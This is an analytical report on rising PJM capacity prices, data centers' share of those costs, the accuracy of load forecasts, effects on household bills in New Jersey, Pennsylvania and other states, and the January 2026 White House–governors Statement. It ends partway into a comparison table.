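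The auction clears the same way whatever the electricity is for. In the invented example, removing 3,000 MW of air conditioning would bring the price back to $50, as would removing the data centers. The monitor in effect tested this in Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025) by raising the forecast peak by 5 percent without assigning the increase to any type of customer. Total payments rose from $14.7 billion to about $24.8 billion under the maximum price PJM was proposing at the time, and to $16.1 billion under a cap of $325.

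Data centers merit separate attention because their demand is new. People were already running air conditioners when capacity cost $28.92. The monitor made this argument in its report on the 2026/27 auction, writing that current conditions "are not the result of organic load growth", as Utility Dive reported. This explains what changed on the demand side, but it doesn't apply to data centers that were already running when prices were low. The monitor's growth-only rerun is a better measure of the change. In the 2025/26 auction, data center growth alone raised payments by 115 percent, according to the monitor's analysis quoted in RTO Insider, compared with 174 percent for all data centers.

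Supply was shrinking at the same time, which makes it hard to give each cause its own share. Suppose instead that data centers add 1,500 MW of demand while plant closures remove 1,500 MW of supply. Either change alone would have raised the price from $50 to $90, but together they use up the surplus and push it to $270. Removing either one would lower the price by $180, so each seems to account for 82 percent of the $220 increase, and the two shares add up to 164 percent.

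The monitor acknowledges the problem. It also reran the 2025/26 auction with different rules, such as counting the plants that PJM was keeping open for reliability, and warned that results from separate runs are "not strictly additive". It described the results as estimates, correct in direction and order of magnitude. Some of its later statements are stronger. In 2025 it wrote that market conditions were "almost entirely" the result of data centers, although it noted in its July 2026 slides that not all of the increase in capacity costs came from them.

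The reruns also hold supply fixed, although owners decide whether to keep old plants open partly based on the prices they expect. If data centers had never arrived and prices had stayed low, more plants would probably have closed, which would have raised the price somewhat. Holding supply fixed matters little for the July 2024 auction, because owners had not yet seen a high price. It matters more for later auctions, so the reruns probably overstate the effect of data centers over several years.

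Data centers' effect on the cost would still be large even after a generous allowance for closures and rule changes. In the monitor's first rerun, which covers an auction with no price collar, removing data centers lowers the forecast peak by about 5 percent and the cost by nearly two-thirds. But the dollar figures only estimate how much less one auction would have cost without data centers if everything else had stayed the same. They can't be used to settle how much of the bill data centers ought to pay.

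### How the price collar hides part of the effect

Between the auctions for 2025/26 and 2028/29, data center demand in PJM's forecast rose by a factor of 2.7, but the cost that the monitor attributes to it fell by about a third. The collar explains much of this mismatch.

The price cap limits what the real auction costs. The price floor has never affected a real auction price, but it appears to affect the reruns without data centers. In the 2026/27 rerun, the auction cost about $8.9 billion, or an average of roughly $182 per MW-day. That is just above that year's floor of about $177, which suggests the floor kept the price from falling further.

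Since the real price can't go above the cap and the rerun price can't go below the floor, the monitor's method cannot show a gap much wider than $150 per MW-day. That is about $7.5 billion a year for the amount of capacity PJM buys. The 2026/27 estimate of $7.3 billion was already close to that limit, so adding more data centers to the forecast could hardly have raised it.

Lahvis and colleagues also cite the monitor's results without the collar, in which data centers would have raised payments by 278 percent for 2026/27 and 283 percent for 2027/28. The monitor puts the total cost of those auctions without the collar at $19.3 billion and $26.3 billion, so the percentages imply that data centers would have added about $14 billion and $19 billion, two to three times the amounts in the table. Customers did not pay the difference, so the table is the right measure of actual costs. The results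 without the collar are a better guide to how much pressure data centers put on the market, and to what customers might face if the collar expires during a shortage.

Without the collar, the quantity of capacity also changes more, by about 5 percent in each year instead of 1 percent or less. This is probably because some existing plants would have failed to sell in the rerun with no price floor. Data centers therefore kept some plants in the market, though at a very high price per megawatt.

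Capacity is also just one part of the cost of power. Monitoring Analytics calculated in its August *Market Monitor Report* (2026) that wholesale power cost $116.53 per megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026, and would have cost $106.05, or 9 percent less, without data centers' effect on capacity payments. Wholesale power cost about $37 more per megawatt-hour than in the same months of 2025, and energy accounted for about $24 of the increase.

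Much of the rise in energy prices had causes other than data centers. The monitor attributes about 35 percent of the rise in the first half of the year to fuel and 45 percent to penalty prices, which apply when operators let flows on a power line exceed its limit. A severe winter storm in January caused many of those penalties, and the monitor thinks PJM applied most of them incorrectly. But data centers also raise energy and transmission costs, which the 9 percent leaves out, as Utility Dive (2026) notes. Data centers' full share of wholesale costs must therefore be higher, but the monitor has not estimated it.

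### How accurate PJM's demand forecasts are

All these estimates rest on forecasts because PJM buys capacity before the demand exists. In an August 2025 letter cited by Lahvis and colleagues, PJM's board attributed about 30 of the 32 GW of expected growth in peak demand between 2024 and 2030 to data centers. PJM's January 2026 forecast shows the summer peak rising from about 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW in 2030, or around 4 percent a year. Measured demand has grown more slowly so far. The monitor reports that average hourly demand rose by 3.7 percent in 2025 and by 2.2 percent in the first seven months of 2026. This comparison is rough because average and peak demand can grow at different rates, and weather affects both.

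The forecast can be out of date by the time PJM uses it. Each year, PJM asks utilities about large new loads in July, receives their answers by early September, reviews them during the fall and publishes its forecast in January (Mooney 2025, *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast*). The December 2025 auction relied on the January 2025 forecast. A few weeks after that auction, PJM lowered its forecast for the summer of 2027 by about 4 GW, which cut the shortfall for 2027/28 from about 6.5 GW to 2.6 GW, according to Utility Dive. Using the newer forecast would not have saved customers much, though, because an auction that is 2.6 GW short still clears at the price cap.

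PJM lowered its near-term forecast partly because it had begun to require firm commitments for large loads expected in the next few years. PJM's *Load Forecast Report* (2026) still includes later projects without such commitments, but at a discount. PJM (2026) also assumed that a large load would use 70 percent of the capacity it had requested unless evidence supported a different figure, and it compared the total with national projections. Power Magazine (2026) reported that the new forecast for the summer 2028 peak, which is used in the next auction, was 4,414 MW lower than the old one. Updated assumptions about electric vehicles and the economy contributed to that reduction. PJM raised its forecast for the mid-2030s at the same time, so it was not predicting a smaller build-out in the long run.

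Duplicate requests are a particular concern because a developer can approach several utilities about a single data center, and PJM may then count it more than once. In October 2025, PJM staff proposed that utilities ask whether each project is a duplicate and that large customers put up money to back the capacity they expect to need. The proposal would also let state commissions review the requests before PJM adds them to its forecast.

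The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025) argued that the requests were implausible in total. Utilities had asked PJM to include 32 GW of large loads for 2028, about as much as some forecasts expected for the entire country. The office estimated that a 1 GW data center costs about $30 billion to build, so 32 GW would require close to $1 trillion of investment in one region within a few years. Its objection applied to the requests as submitted, before PJM's review. The forecast for the 2028/29 auction included 16.4 GW of data center growth, about half of what utilities had asked for. PJM evidently did not accept the requests at face value, but the lower figure could still be wrong.

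PJM's *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (2026) compares forecasts for large loads with what utilities recorded in the summer of 2025. According to a summary by Lahvis and colleagues, the results varied widely by zone. Large loads were 14 percent above the forecast in Commonwealth Edison's zone in northern Illinois and 12 percent above it in Dominion's zone, which includes the large cluster of data centers in northern Virginia. They were 2 percent below the forecast in American Electric Power's zone and 12 percent below it in the zone of PSE&G, a New Jersey utility. In three other zones, none of the extra load in the forecast appeared.

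PJM underestimated demand in two of the most important data center areas, which is evidence against the idea that its forecasts are always inflated. But this comparison of actual and forecast demand has weaknesses. Boyd (2026), presenting it for PJM, noted that the data came from utilities and might include loads other than data centers. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026) asked whether PJM had adjusted both sets of figures for weather in the same way, and complained that PJM had not addressed questions the office sent in March.

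A bigger limitation is that the check covers one early summer. The 2025/26 auction was based on about 4,700 MW of data center growth, and the 2028/29 auction on three and a half times as much, including projects that still had to be built. Accuracy in the first case is weak evidence of accuracy in the second. The total peak for 2025 is an even weaker test. PJM had forecast about 154,000 MW under normal weather and the actual peak was over 161,000 MW, but the American Public Power Association (2026) attributes the difference to a June heat wave.

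The effect of a forecast error on the price also depends on its size. The July 2026 auction fell 6,831 MW short, which corresponds to more than 7,000 MW of peak demand. The price would have fallen below the cap only if more than 40 percent of the forecast data center growth had been missing. An error of 2,000 or 3,000 MW would have made the shortage look worse than it was without changing what customers paid. That margin looked large in July, but the utilities' lower fall forecasts could use up most of it. Beyond that margin the demand curve is steep, so removing a few thousand more megawatts could lower the price a great deal.

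The monitor considers the uncertainty in these forecasts so extreme that it "raises questions about the meaning of clearing a capacity auction" based on them. PJM can correct its demand estimate in the smaller auctions that follow, but it cannot change the price it has already agreed to pay in the main auction.

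## How auction prices reached household bills from June 2025

Households began paying for the July 2024 auction on June 1, 2025, when the delivery year it covered began. Typical bills in New Jersey rose by 17 to 20 percent. A year later the capacity price went up again. New Jersey bills hardly changed, but default supply prices at some Pennsylvania utilities rose by more than 10 percent. Supply contracts and state rules affect when auction prices reach household bills and how much of them customers see.

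### What a household's share of capacity costs

Suppose a supplier must buy 3 kW of capacity, or 0.003 MW, to serve one home. Over a 30-day month:

monthly cost = 0.003 MW × price per MW-day × 30 days

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Monthly cost of 3 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.60 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $24.29 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $29.63 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $30.01 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $29.25 |

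Nearly all of the increase came in the first step. Prices for the next two delivery years are already known and close to the current price, so the main auctions should add little more to bills before June 2029, though old contracts can still delay some of the earlier increase.

These are regional prices, and prices were higher in some zones. Lahvis and colleagues put New Jersey's price for 2024/25 at $53.60, so capacity for the same home there already cost its supplier $4.82 a month before the jump. For 2025/26, PJM (2025) lists $466.35 in the Baltimore Gas and Electric (BGE) zone and $444.26 in Dominion's. At those prices, 3 kW of capacity costs about $42 a month in BGE's zone and $40 in Dominion's.

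The example also assumes the supplier has to buy 3 kW. If 3 kW is the home's share of last summer's peak, the supplier must apply PJM's scaling factor and a reliability adjustment like the 0.9401 for 2028/29. The adjustment alone would lower the cost by about 6 percent, and growth in the zone could raise it again.

Three kilowatts is a fairly high peak for a home that uses 650 kWh a month, the amount New Jersey assumes for its typical bills. That home draws 0.9 kW on average, so its peak would be more than three times its average. PJM's 2025 peak was only 1.7 times its average load, because many businesses use power more evenly than homes do. If the home's peak is 2 kW instead, the cost at $269.92 per MW-day falls to about $16 a month.

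Default service usually charges a single price per kilowatt-hour, so a household without an air conditioner may pay the same rate for capacity as a neighbor who runs one through every heat wave.

### New Jersey's jump in 2025 and pause in 2026

New Jersey's default service passes on wholesale costs without a markup, so it is a good place to look for the effect of PJM's capacity auction. The state auctions default supply every February, and the results take effect in June. The changes below are for a home using 650 kWh a month and come from the New Jersey Board of Public Utilities (2025, 2026).

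| Utility | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic City Electric | +$28.02 (17.2%) | +$0.22 (0.1%) |
| Jersey Central Power & Light | +$22.67 (20.2%) | +$2.23 (1.6%) |
| PSE&G | +$26.87 (17.2%) | −$3.23 (−1.8%) |
| Rockland Electric | +$25.48 (18.2%) | −$1.17 (−0.7%) |

The board's president, Christine Guhl-Sadovy, said that PJM's capacity auction was the main cause of the 2025 increases, according to Utility Dive. The rise in New Jersey's capacity price from $53.60 to $269.92 adds about $19 a month for a home with 3 kW and $13 for one with 2 kW. That is between just under half and most of the increase, depending on the utility and the home, which is broadly consistent with her statement.

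The state's utilities buy only a third of the supply for homes and small businesses each February, on three-year contracts, which should have limited the increase. But suppliers with older contracts must also have passed on higher capacity costs. If only the newest third had become more expensive, its price would have had to rise by about 12 cents per kWh to produce PSE&G's increase. That is more than the entire winning price for PSE&G, which was 10.9 cents in 2026 and slightly lower in 2025.

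It is harder to explain why New Jersey bills held fairly steady in June 2026. The state's capacity price rose by 22 percent, which adds about $5 a month for a household with a 3 kW capacity obligation. The board partly credits the price collar. When PJM reran that auction without the collar, the price was $388.57 per MW-day, which would have added roughly another $5 a month. The collar therefore explains why bills did not rise more, but something else must have offset the first $5.

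The most likely offset is the end of the contracts signed in February 2023. Energy in PJM had averaged $80 per megawatt-hour in 2022, so suppliers probably asked for high prices that winter. When those contracts expired in May 2026, cheaper ones could replace them. If so, the relief happened only once.

On her first day in office in January 2026, New Jersey Governor Mikie Sherrill declared a state of emergency over utility costs and ordered bill credits to offset any June increase. The board's figures exclude those credits, so bills were flat even without state aid, but they remained at the higher level of 2025. In WHYY's *New Jersey ratepayers will catch a break on electricity prices*, Brian Lipman, who represents the state's utility customers, says, "The pain is still there, but at least we're not increasing it."

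### Pennsylvania's staggered increases

Each Pennsylvania utility publishes a "price to compare", the default supply price that customers can compare with other suppliers' offers. It normally changes every June and December. The 2025 prices below come from the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (2025), and the 2026 prices from Beaver County Radio's *PUC Alerts Consumers to June 1 Electric Price Changes*. The June 2026 prices for Duquesne Light and PECO were estimates.

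| Utility | Before June 2025 | June 2025 | Before June 2026 | June 2026 | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duquesne Light | 10.85¢ | 12.43¢ | 13.75¢ | 14.14¢ | 30% |
| Met-Ed | 11.01¢ | 11.90¢ | 12.97¢ | 13.95¢ | 27% |
| Penelec | 10.47¢ | 11.00¢ | 11.75¢ | 13.14¢ | 25% |
| PECO | 9.24¢ | 10.40¢ | 11.02¢ | 11.57¢ | 25% |
| PPL | 10.77¢ | 12.49¢ | 12.95¢ | 13.15¢ | 22% |
| Penn Power | 11.17¢ | 11.86¢ | 12.61¢ | 13.48¢ | 21% |

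These are increases in the supply price, so they overstate the effect on the whole bill. Supply makes up about half of a typical PECO bill, according to WHYY's *PECO bills will rise by about $5 on average starting June 1*.

Five of the state's 11 regulated utilities raised prices by more than 12 percent in June 2025, and none of those five raised them by more than 5 percent in June 2026, according to a list published by The Keystone (2026). The other six had raised prices by less than 9 percent in 2025, or lowered them, and each raised them by at least 6.9 percent the next year. Wellsboro Electric's price rose 40 percent in 2025 and less than 2 percent in 2026, while Penelec's rose 5 percent and then nearly 12 percent.

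Differences in how utilities buy power would produce this pattern. A utility with mostly short contracts passes on a new price quickly, while one with longer contracts passes it on in steps. A single June increase is therefore a poor measure of how the auction affected a utility's customers. The totals in the table differ much less than the individual steps.

Prices rose again on December 1, 2026, by double-digit percentages at some utilities, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Double-digit electricity price increases hit Pennsylvania* (2026). Altoona Mirror's *Penelec rates to increase 3.21%* (2026) gives a new price of 13.56 cents for Penelec, or about $3 more a month. Thrasher's *PECO residential electric supply rates rising Dec. 1* (2026) reports that PECO's change adds nearly $9 to the average monthly bill, and CBS News' *PECO bills set to increase by over 5%* puts the increase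 at 5.4 percent. If supply is half the bill, PECO's supply price rose by about 11 percent.

PJM's capacity price changes in June, not December, so no new auction price took effect that day. The increases must come from newer contracts replacing older ones, higher energy prices, or the utilities' own adjustments. Some of this may be the delayed effect of the 2025 and 2026 capacity price increases.

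### Maryland, Virginia, Ohio and Illinois

In July 2025, PJM expected the new capacity price to raise some customers' bills by 1.5 to 5 percent from June 2026. The conversion gives a similar increase of about $5 for 3 kW, or 3.6 percent of a $150 bill. But PJM also said some customers' rates could fall, because the price in two zones was coming down from a very high level.

One of these zones was BGE's, in Maryland, where the price fell from $466.35 to $329.17. That lowers the monthly cost of 3 kW by about $12. Any saving depends on what suppliers had already agreed to pay, and a high price locked in during 2025 could last beyond the delivery year.

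Maryland has also returned money to customers. Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs* (2026) lists $200 million in direct rebates in 2025 and $100 million through the Utility RELIEF Act, a 2026 state law. Split equally among an assumed two million households, the $200 million comes to $100 each. By comparison, a year of capacity for a 3 kW home cost about $510 at BGE's 2025/26 price. The administration that signed the act forecasts that the law as a whole will cut electric and gas bills by hundreds of dollars a year.

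The other expensive zone was Dominion's, in Virginia, where the price fell from $444.26 to $329.17. Dominion also sells capacity from its own plants, which offsets much of what it pays when the price is high. The auction would therefore add far less to a typical Dominion household's bill than the $40 a month in the conversion. When households pay depends on when the state commission lets Dominion recover its costs.

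Ohio and the part of Illinois in PJM paid the regional price in both years, so 3 kW of capacity cost a supplier $24.29 a month from June 2025 and $29.63 from June 2026. Customers in both states can choose a supplier. A household on a fixed-price contract may not see an increase until it renews, while one on default service may already have paid more for months. These figures are suppliers' costs, and household bills may change by different amounts.

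### Other reasons bills went up

Capacity was the fastest-growing part of the wholesale cost of power in 2025, but energy costs rose more in dollar terms. The table uses costs per megawatt-hour from Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026).

| Part of the cost | 2024 | 2025 | Increase | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $32.59 | $49.28 | $16.69 | 61% |
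| Capacity | $3.61 | $13.09 | $9.48 | 35% |
| Transmission | $17.73 | $18.53 | $0.80 | 3% |
| Other | $1.60 | $1.77 | $0.17 | 1% |
| Total | $55.52 | $82.67 | $27.15 | 100% |

Capacity's share of the total cost rose from 6.5 percent in 2024 to 15.8 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure understates the change because the new price applied for only seven months. Capacity averaged 5.4 percent of the monthly cost from January through May and 22.4 percent from June through December. From June, capacity cost more than transmission for the first time since 2019.

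The split between energy and capacity did not change much in 2026. Energy accounted for about 61 percent of the rise in wholesale costs in the first half of the year and capacity for only 34 percent, according to Monitoring Analytics. Data centers raise energy prices too, so their effect on wholesale costs is not limited to the capacity share.

Fuel explains most of the rise in energy prices in 2025. Of the $17 increase in the average price per megawatt-hour, the monitor attributes $9.94, or 58.5 percent, to fuel and related supplies. The contribution from natural gas alone rose from $13.41 to $22.21. Penalty prices for overloaded power lines added another $2.64. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (2025) cited both gas prices and capacity costs in explaining the June 2025 increases.

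The January 2026 storm had a larger but shorter effect. Energy cost $155 per megawatt-hour that month, up from $56 in December, and capacity's share of the wholesale cost dropped to 8 percent even though the price of capacity did not fall. Households with a fixed supply price did not pay January's prices directly, but suppliers who lost money that month, or saw others lose it, had reason to ask for higher prices in their next contracts. This may have contributed to Pennsylvania customers' current bills.

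Wholesale costs also exclude the cost of local wires. Atlantic City Electric's typical bill for 650 kWh rose from $190.62 after the June 2025 increase to $201.54 the following February. Annual supply auction prices did not change in between, so the extra $10.92 presumably came from other charges. That is more than the higher capacity price of June 2026 would add to the bill of a 3 kW home. PSE&G's bill rose by only 75 cents over the same months, so the cause was probably specific to Atlantic City Electric.

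New Jersey also requires suppliers to obtain some of their power from renewable sources, which adds to their costs. In the state's separate auction for large businesses, where the price mainly covers capacity and this requirement, suppliers won contracts for 2026/27 at $598 to $680 per MW-day. PJM's capacity price was $329.17, which leaves roughly $270 to $350 for everything else. The renewable requirement is probably the largest part of that. Household contracts combine these costs with the cost of energy, so the individual costs are harder to identify.

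### Whether growing demand can lower rates

There is a reasonable argument that data centers should make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Much of a utility's cost is fixed. A power line, for example, costs about the same whether it is half full or nearly full, so each customer pays less when more customers share that cost.

Growth in demand lowers a utility's average cost only when serving the new demand costs less per kWh than serving the existing demand. For example, a utility that spends $1 billion a year on its wires and delivers 10 billion kWh has an average wires cost of 10 cents per kWh. If new data centers add 2 billion kWh and the existing wires can handle it, the average falls to 8.3 cents. If the utility must spend another $300 million a year to serve them, the average rises to 10.8 cents. The break-even point is $200 million a year, which is 2 billion kWh at the original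 10 cents.

PJM's transmission costs are an example of this effect. They rose by 8 percent in 2025, from $13.9 billion to $15.0 billion, while load rose by 3.4 percent. If the $15.0 billion had been spread over 2024's load, transmission would have cost $19.16 per megawatt-hour instead of $18.53. For a home using 650 kWh a month, load growth saved about 41 cents on each monthly bill. This overstates the saving if utilities built some of the new lines to serve the growth.

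The capacity increase cost the same home about $6 a month on average over the year, based on the monitor's average cost for all customers. Demand growth did not cause all of that increase, but even if it caused only half, the home lost about seven times as much on capacity as it gained on transmission.

When capacity is short, new customers cannot lower bills by sharing the cost of spare plants, because there are none, and their demand raises the capacity price for everyone. But a utility that owns surplus plants can sell more power from them, and the customers already paying for those plants gain if regulators pass on the revenue. In restructured states, new demand can lower the wires part of a household's bill but still raise the supply part.

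New supply would eventually lower capacity prices, but new plants now cost so much to build that demand growth could keep prices high even after the shortage ends.

Flexible data centers would improve the odds that existing customers pay less as demand grows. Lahvis and colleagues cite a March 2026 study by Yury Dvorkin and Abraham Silverman, which modeled different ways of connecting data centers in PJM. In the model, total costs were $15 to $16 billion a year lower when new loads could connect without a guarantee of uninterrupted power than when every load had to have one. This is good evidence that flexible growth is cheaper than inflexible growth, but it does not establish that existing customers would pay less than with no growth at all.

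Average rates can also mislead, because they cover every type of customer and data centers often pay less per kWh than homes. In a hypothetical state, households use 10 billion kWh at 15 cents per kWh. Data centers then add 5 billion kWh at 8 cents, and the household price rises to 16 cents. The state's average price falls from 15 cents to 13.3 cents, although every household is paying more. A study that finds lower average rates in fast-growing states needs to check household rates separately before anyone uses it to reassure households. The prices that states set for data centers determine how much of the fixed cost data centers pay.

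### Households that struggle to pay

Atlantic City Electric's June 2025 increase of $28 a month comes to $336 a year. That is 1.3 percent of income for a household earning $25,000 and less than 0.3 percent for one earning $125,000. The full bill after the increase, about $2,290 a year, would equal 9 percent of the $25,000 income.

The timing makes this worse because prices change on June 1, just as people turn on their air conditioners. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission warned of this in *PUC Alerts Consumers to June 1 Electric Price Changes* (2026) and urged at-risk households to review their usage before the heat arrived. New Jersey's Winter Termination Program protects qualifying customers from losing service for unpaid bills, but only from November 15 to March 15. A family that falls behind in July gets no help from the program until November, and even then it delays a shutoff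 without canceling the debt.

New Jersey's bill credits go to every household, so they are simple to deliver and nobody misses out by failing to apply. But some of the money goes to households that could have afforded the increase, leaving less for those most likely to fall behind on their bills. A one-time credit also does not lower the underlying price. Based on current auction results, the capacity part of that price will stay near its present level until at least mid-2029.

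## The White House statement of January 2026 and PJM's reply

In the second half of 2025, PJM tried and failed to get its members to agree on rules for data centers. On January 16, 2026, the Trump administration and the governors of all 13 PJM states announced their own demands, and PJM's board issued its decision a few hours later. The officials and the board both wanted PJM to buy new capacity outside the regular auction, but they differed on how fast to move, how to divide the cost and whether to keep the price collar.

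### The failed negotiations of 2025

In August 2025, PJM's board opened a Critical Issue Fast Path, an accelerated version of the process in which members debate and vote on PJM's rules. PJM wanted a proposal on large loads that it could file with FERC by December.

PJM first proposed connecting data centers without buying capacity for them. Bresler and Horger (2025), in *Large Load Additions PJM Conceptual Proposal and Request for Member Feedback*, called this non-capacity-backed load. New loads of 50 MW or more would pay nothing for capacity, and in return PJM could have their power cut before it called on the customers it pays to reduce demand. PJM would ask for volunteers first and, if there were too few, impose the arrangement on other large loads until the shortage was gone.

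In PJM's example, the region needs 135,000 MW but has 130,000 MW. Volunteers cover 2,500 MW of the gap. PJM spreads the other 2,500 MW across areas in proportion to their remaining new large loads, not counting loads that bring their own supply. An area with a third of those loads has to accept 833 MW of it. PJM then lowers the reliability requirement to 130,000 MW, so the auction no longer falls short and the price can drop below the maximum.

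PJM calculated that data centers could save money by relying on backup generators instead of paying for capacity. At $325 per MW-day, capacity costs $118,625 per megawatt each year. Diesel for the generators costs about $284 per megawatt-hour, so a data center would spend less unless it had to run them for more than 417 hours a year. The calculation covers only fuel, though, and a company whose business depends on its servers may value certainty more than the saving.

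The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, objected that the plan relied on unsupported assumptions and lacked the detail customers needed to judge it, Utility Dive reported. Amazon asked PJM to drop the plan, and the market monitor called it unworkable and said it would shift costs onto other data centers. Canary Media reported that opponents also warned of court challenges, because states decide which customers can connect to the grids of state-regulated utilities.

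PJM withdrew the mandatory part on October 1. Horger (2025), in *Large Load Additions CIFP Update*, proposed relying on existing voluntary programs to cut demand and raised the possibility of using PJM's "reliability backstop" early. This rule lets PJM seek new capacity on longer contracts, but only after three auctions in a row have fallen short. Evergreen Action, a climate advocacy group, called the revision "a blatant retreat from responsibility".

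PJM's members rejected all 12 proposals put to them in November. One came from state legislators led by Katie Fry Hester, a Maryland senator. Under that proposal, according to Conduit Street's *PJM Rejects Data Center Proposals, Board Still Advancing Plan* (2025), PJM would have stopped buying capacity for large new data centers and treated any part of their demand not matched by new supply as interruptible. Another came from four governors, two utilities and the Data Center Coalition (2025), who wanted faster connections for new plants and one more auction under the price collar. The decision then went to PJM's board.

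According to the National Governors Association's *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability*, the governors' staffs began meeting in June 2025, and the governors asked for a say in filling two seats on PJM's board. In September, Governor Shapiro threatened to take Pennsylvania out of PJM.

On January 12, 2026, President Trump wrote, "I never want Americans to pay higher Electricity bills because of Data Centers," in a post quoted in E&E News' *Trump wants data centers to pay for power*. He said technology companies must "pay their own way", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Tech Giants Must Bear Cost of Data Center Electricity* (2026). The next day, Microsoft promised to pay more for the electricity its data centers use, according to E&E News' *Microsoft vows to shield utility customers from data center costs*.

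### What the governors and the White House asked for

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who lead the White House's National Energy Dominance Council, signed the "Statement of Principles Regarding PJM" with all 13 governors. The mayor of Washington, D.C., did not take part, according to Inside Climate News' *Clean Energy Advocates Criticize ‘Glaring’ Omission in White House Plan*.

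Sources disagree on when the Statement was signed. The National Governors Association says January 15, while PJM (2026) dates the Statement January 16. The federal fact sheet, the Department of Energy's *Building A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026), gives both dates. The public event was on Friday, January 16, and the Pennsylvania Governor's Office said Shapiro signed that day, so the signers may not all have signed at the same time.

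The Statement contains six requests to PJM and a promise from the governors. The main request is to begin a backstop auction by September 2026, with 15 years of price certainty for the new plants that win. PJM had fallen short in only one auction at that point, so it would need FERC to change the three-auction rule. The signers told PJM to file quickly and wrote that "no further CIFP processes are necessary", referring to PJM's fast-track process. *Exploring the New Math Puzzle of a PJM Intervention*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quotes that line.

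The Statement then calls on PJM to charge the cost of the new capacity to load-serving entities whose new data centers "have not self-procured new capacity or agreed to be curtailable". *White House And Governors Call For PJM Emergency Procurement Auction* (Hug, 2026) notes that any cost left over would go to load-serving entities according to their "remaining net short position". A load-serving entity is short if its own plants and contracts cover less capacity than its customers need.

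Households could pay because of this second step. Suppose PJM buys 7,000 MW, but new data centers that have neither secured capacity nor agreed to curtailment account for only 5,000 MW. Suppliers that are short of capacity would pay for the other 2,000 MW, even if they serve no data centers. That remainder grows as more data centers qualify for an exemption, unless PJM buys less.

The leftover cost is easy to miss, and in comments that PJM (2026) collected in February, Pennsylvania's consumer advocate wrote that the Statement assigned all the costs to suppliers with such data centers. Staff at New Jersey's utility commission opposed charging suppliers for being short and wanted the cost allocated according to data center demand. Old Dominion Electric Cooperative also preferred to charge data centers, but said that if PJM spread the cost more widely, it should at least exempt suppliers that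 had already secured their own generation.

The governors agreed to use their powers to have state commissions protect households and assign the cost to new data centers when suppliers pass it on to customers. The National Governors Association expects commissions to do this through separate rates for large loads.

The signers also wanted PJM to keep the price collar for two more auctions. They asked it to count a large new load in its forecast only if the customer had made a firm commitment, such as a signed service agreement or collateral. They also asked it to study proposed power plants faster, with a target of 150 days or less for each group.

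Finally, the signers called for a "return to market fundamentals", with a reformed capacity market in time for the May 2027 auction, but did not specify the reforms. In *The devil is in the details*, the Citizens Utility Board worried that the phrase might mean a market that favors expensive fossil fuel plants.

### What the Statement can and cannot require

The Statement does not bind PJM, FERC or the technology companies. Burgum called the plan "essentially guidance", according to Energy Connects' *Trump Pushes for Emergency Power Auction to Support AI Boom* (2026). PJM would still have to file the changes for FERC's approval. To force them on PJM, a state filing a complaint or FERC opening its own case would have to show that the existing rules were unjust or unreasonable.

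Political pressure still mattered. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, attended the event and later called the agreement "a monumental moment", according to Advanced Energy United, a clean energy industry group. But her praise did not commit FERC to approving whatever PJM filed. Capstone, a research firm, told clients that the Statement was "policy signaling, not an imminent market reform" and that an auction was at least six to 12 months away.

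The governors also had limited power to keep their promise. Kent Chandler, a former chair of Kentucky's utility commission, argued in comments republished in the R Street Institute's *White House Backs State Govs In Push For PJM Changes* that governors have no real authority over their state commissions. Governors can propose laws and, in many states, appoint commissioners, but they generally can't order a commission to approve a particular rate.

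Under the Statement's cost rule, PJM would charge suppliers. A data center company could avoid the charge by securing new capacity or agreeing to curtailment. If it did neither, it would pay through whatever rate its state approved, but it would not have to own a power plant. News reports often gave the impression that the plan would force technology companies to buy plants. 6abc's *White House, governors seek to fix AI-driven power shortages, price spikes* (2026), for example, described an auction in which the companies would bid on contracts to build them.

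The Energy Department also said that data centers would pay "whether they show up and use the power or not". Charging suppliers can't easily guarantee that, because a supplier has no customer to bill if the data center never opens. States or utilities would need binding contracts or deposits before anyone built the plants. Some data center companies have since promised to pay the full cost of new supply even if they don't use it, under a separate White House pledge described by the Maryland Governor's Office. That pledge is also voluntary. *Trump expands pledge aimed at shielding consumers from energy cost hikes* (Boak, 2026) reports that governors and electricity companies joined it in July.

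Technology companies had good reason to like the plan. Ma and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump says he’ll make tech firms pay for power. They’d love to* that the companies had been looking for power everywhere they could. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had already worked with power companies on a backstop proposal in PJM's own process.

### The $15 billion of new plants

The administration said the agreement would bring more than $15 billion of new power plants. The Department of the Interior's *National Energy Dominance Council Announces Landmark Agreement to Restore Grid Reliability* (2026) claims that leading technology companies had "committed to funding this new generation capacity", but names no company or project. The Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026) makes the weaker claim that officials were urging PJM to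 change its rules so the plants would get built.

An anonymous White House official told Bloomberg that income from the auction was expected to support the $15 billion, according to Industrial Info Resources' *White House Meeting Calls for PJM Emergency Power Auction*. The figure therefore seems to be an estimate of what a future auction could fund, and PJM had not yet agreed to hold one.

Even if the $15 billion were raised, the plants it paid for would cover only part of the expected shortage. Jefferies estimated that it could add up to 7.5 GW. Aurora Energy Research estimated 6 to 10 GW and expects the shortfall to reach 24 GW by 2030, Latitude Media reported. At $3,000 per kilowatt, the BNP Paribas estimate for a combined-cycle gas plant, $15 billion would buy only 5 GW.

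### PJM's letter of January 16

PJM's board had started on its letter before the Statement came out. The board discussed a draft on January 8 (PJM, 2026, minutes of January 8) and finalized the text on January 16, at a meeting that began around 3 p.m. (PJM, 2026, minutes of January 16). Behr (2026) pointed out in *White House, states plunge into power market politics* that the letter did not directly address the governors' proposal.

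The table compares the Statement with PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026) and draws partly on Latham & Watkins' *US Data Center Demand* (2026).

| Subject | Statement | Board letter |
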